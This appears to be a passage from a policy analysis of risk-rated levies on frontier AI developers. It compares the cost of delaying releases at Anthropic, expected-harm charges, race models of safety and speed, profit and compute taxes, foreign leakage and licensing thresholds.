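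This overstates the cost of a delay, because Anthropic would keep selling its existing models while it tested the next one and would mainly lose growth. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue grew about 47% in the quarter, or roughly 14% a month. If all of that growth depended on new models, a month's delay would cost about $770 million in sales. At Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15%, the lost profit would be about $115 million.

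| What a month's delay costs | Amount | Delay that $36 million would cover |
|---|---|---|
| All sales | $5.65 billion | 5 hours |
| One month's growth in sales | $770 million | 1.4 days |
| Profit on that growth | $115 million | 10 days |

The middle estimate is probably the closest, because Anthropic would save little by waiting. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of infrastructure deals, 70% of which, by value, Anthropic cannot cancel. It has to pay for that computing capacity even if the capacity sits idle.

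None of these estimates includes lost market position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research.

Anthropic is also much larger than A and B, so its levy would be larger. If it spent $20 billion a year on training, ten times as much as B, the gap would be $360 million, enough to cover two weeks of delay at the middle estimate. But the value of a month is rising. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reports annualized revenue of $81 billion in November, or $6.75 billion a month.

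A developer may also take safety steps that lose money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A levy discount would make caution easier to justify to shareholders. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would pay for safety.

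### A charge equal to expected harm

A regulator could base the levy on the harm a developer is expected to cause instead of on its training budget. If a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, and the levy would be the same amount. Halving the risk would cut the levy by $500 million a year for as long as the improvement lasted.

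The next table shows how the result depends on the assumed probability. The last column values a month of delay at $770 million.

| Yearly chance of $1 trillion in damage | Charge | Discount for halving the risk | Delay the discount would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $5 million | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $50 million | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $500 million | 20 days |
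| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $5 billion | 6.5 months |
| 1 in 10 | $100 billion | $50 billion | More than 5 years |

On this scale, $36 million is the right discount for halving a risk of about 1 in 14,000. A tenfold error in the probability changes every amount tenfold, and estimates of AI risk can easily differ by more. A leading developer would hardly notice the levy at a risk of 1 in 100,000, but at 1 in 10 the levy would exceed a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, so it would work as a ban.

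A levy should cover only the harm that liability leaves out. In the 1-in-1,000 case, a developer that would certainly be liable and could pay $200 billion in damages should therefore owe $800 million instead of $1 billion.

A developer owes a levy on training whether or not it makes a profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and a charge of $1 billion a year would have added $250 million to that loss. It could have paid, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. A start-up with the same risk and no sales would have to ask its investors for the money. That could stop some useful projects, but it would also give investors a reason to ask how dangerous the work was.

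### The prize for getting ahead

Developers may be racing for a prize worth more than their current sales. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three identical developers during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A faster developer is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys the value of all three.

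Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the industry's cumulative hazard, which is the sum of its monthly risks of catastrophe. A competing developer accepts the delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future income, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, an r of 0.25%, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5, the right-hand side is 8.3%. If a common rule made all three developers move together, none could gain a lead, and the industry would accept any delay with a V of at least r, or 0.25%.

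In Gan's main scenario, takeoff lasts 18 months with competition and 69 months under the common rule, and the rule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from an AI Futures Project scenario. If the chance with competition is 25% instead, the rule reduces it to about 4%.

The model has no levy, but the size of the charge on speed can be calculated by adding one to its equations. Gaining a month is worth 2.75% of a developer's stake in the outcome. At the common rule's pace, the developer's share of the extra risk offsets only 0.08%, so the charge would have to be about 2.7% of its stake for each month gained to offset the rest. Before Anthropic listed its shares, media reports suggested it was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). If that is its stake, the charge would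 be $40 billion to $53 billion for each month gained.

In the 25% scenario, the charge falls to about 0.5% of the stake, or $7 billion to $10 billion a month. The charge is smaller because Gan sets the strength of competition so that developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and when the danger is lower, a smaller prize is enough to explain that choice. Both figures are far above the $770 million estimate based on sales. They are only illustrations, since the model leaves out income from customers and holds each developer's research share constant.

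A modifier would mostly reward care, which helps less than slowing down in this model. If every developer raises the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. The fall would be larger if developers didn't respond by racing faster. Gan makes the same point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed.

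### Could a discount make a rival more reckless?

Helping the safer developer can backfire if its rival takes more risk to keep up. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. A disaster destroys the winner's prize and harms everyone.

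In the model, a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Here Xₛ is the computing power a developer spends on safety and p is its performance. A and α describe how productive safety work is, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of values, so their findings are patterns in those cases rather than general proofs.

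They found that cheaper computing power for a developer only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rival often makes a disaster more likely. The rival faces a stronger competitor, so it moves resources from safety to performance, and the favoured developer may not add enough safety to make up for this. A very large subsidy has the opposite effect, because the rival no longer has a realistic chance of winning and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. However, such a subsidy also creates something close to a monopoly.

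Developer A could cause the same problem by spending its levy discount on faster training. But the subsidy in the model makes computing power cheaper however the developer uses it, while a levy discount depends on care. B can earn the discount too, and its levy would rise if it cut corners to catch up. In a summary of the research, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen suggests that discounts for passing a safety audit would probably work much better than changing prices alone, though the model doesn't test this.

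Anthropic's computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, so a $500 million discount would pay for only about 2% of a year's computing at that rate. A discount that small is unlikely to frighten a rival into abandoning its precautions.

Jensen and colleagues also describe a 2021 model by The Anh Han and others, in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk. Only the taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation. But subsidies need public money, whereas a levy can use careless developers' payments to fund discounts for careful ones.

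### Taxes on profit and on computing power

Suppose A and B each make a profit of $200 million and spend their $2 billion training budgets entirely on computing power. The three charges below would all raise $84 million.

| Charge | A pays | B pays | B's saving if it works as safely as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% tax on profit | $42 million | $42 million | None |
| 2.1% tax on computing power | $42 million | $42 million | None |
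| Risk-rated levy | $24 million | $60 million | $36 million |

A profit tax reduces the rewards for caution and haste by the same proportion. If a developer can make an extra $30 million by skipping a safety test, a 21% tax leaves it with $23.7 million of that, so it still skips the test. A developer that makes a loss owes no tax, however dangerous its work is.

Sharing profits among developers might do more than a levy to discourage them from cutting safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on a race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, adding a promise by developers to share extremely large profits. In the original model, a developer's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Developers are more willing to cut safety if they would hate to see a rival win. Giving the losers part of the winner's profits could weaken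 that motive. An ordinary profit tax goes to the government, so it would not make losing any less painful.

A tax on computing power slows training but charges A and B the same. It could make developers less safe, because safety research and testing also need computing power. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a higher price improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β, where β measures how quickly extra computing power improves performance.

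Suppose, for example, that α and β are both 0.5 and a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are 9 to 1. If the tax makes the developer halve its computing power for both purposes, the odds improve to 10.7 to 1 when θ is 1.5, but worsen to 7.6 to 1 when θ is 0.5. A levy based on training spending would have a similar effect through its average charge. The regulator could reduce that problem by excluding safety work from the exposure base, although developers would then try to relabel other work as safety research.

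### Developers in other countries

A levy that only American developers paid could help their foreign rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats safety testing as a delay and argues that competition between the United States and China leads developers to keep that delay as short as possible. Its evidence includes AI companies closing their safety teams, but they may have done so for other reasons.

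Gan's model shows how much less effective a levy could be if it reached only some developers. If one of the model's three developers slows to the pace that a rule binding all three would set, the other two slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Binding all three would reduce it about four times as much.

A government could extend the levy to every developer that sells in its market, wherever it trains its models. New York's act already covers companies that deploy or operate frontier models in the state. A foreign developer that refused inspection would get the highest modifier. This would work best for a country with many valuable customers, but the levy would not reach a developer that sold nothing there or let people download its models for free. Faivre and Cen list this kind of leakage among the pitfalls of taxing AI.

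The government could also return the revenue to developers so that the industry as a whole paid nothing extra. If it divided the $84 million equally, A would receive a net $18 million and B would pay a net $18 million. The $36 million gap would remain, and A would have no financial reason to leave. But the levy would no longer discourage activity or pay for audits, and B would still have a reason to move abroad, where its work could be just as dangerous.

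### When to forbid instead

No charge could match the worst possible harm. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic has warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Human extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion by the earlier apocalypse insurance calculation. Anthropic's $146.6 billion would cover one year's expected harm only if that year's chance of extinction was below about 1 in 550,000. Above that, a full charge would bankrupt the company, and a smaller one would let it impose the rest of the risk on everyone else.

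A levy also lets the developer decide whether to go ahead. Suppose a regulator thinks a training run has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and charges $10 billion for it. A developer that expects to earn $50 billion will pay. If the true chance is 10%, the expected harm is $100 billion, and a ban would have prevented a run that should not have happened. If the true chance is 0.1%, a ban would have sacrificed $50 billion of earnings to avoid $1 billion of expected harm. Bans therefore make most sense where underestimating the danger would be far worse than overestimating it, especially when the damage would be irreversible.

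Developers may also come to treat payment as permission. A developer that had paid $10 billion could tell a court, or its worried staff, that it had paid what it owed the public. Governments might grow used to the money too, and the treasury would lose $36 million a year if B became as safe as A. The law could state that payment is no defence in court and limit how long a developer may operate with the highest modifier. Sending the revenue to a fund that no ministry depends on would reduce the government's financial interest in developers remaining dangerous.

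Licensing avoids some of these problems because a rich developer can't buy its way past a refusal. But a licence, like other rules, doesn't reward care beyond what its conditions require. The regulator also has to set those conditions without knowing how productive safety research will be, the uncertainty that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines. If the conditions are too strict, developers may be unable to meet them for years. The earlier argument for staged approval has the same weakness, since it depends on the regulator judging the danger well.

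A government could require a licence for any project with more than a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and charge the levy on projects with a lower risk. A developer with a 1-in-2,000 chance would need no licence but would owe $500 million a year, and it could save $250 million of that by halving the risk again. The same inspections could be used for both licensing and setting the levy.

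A developer just above the threshold could lose months of sales while it waited for a licence, which would bring back the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic to play down dangerous abilities. It would be sensible to use the levy for precautions that mainly cost money, such as better security, and licence conditions for those that take time, such as finishing dangerous-capability tests before release. The conditions would apply to every developer so that none gains a lead by skipping these precautions.
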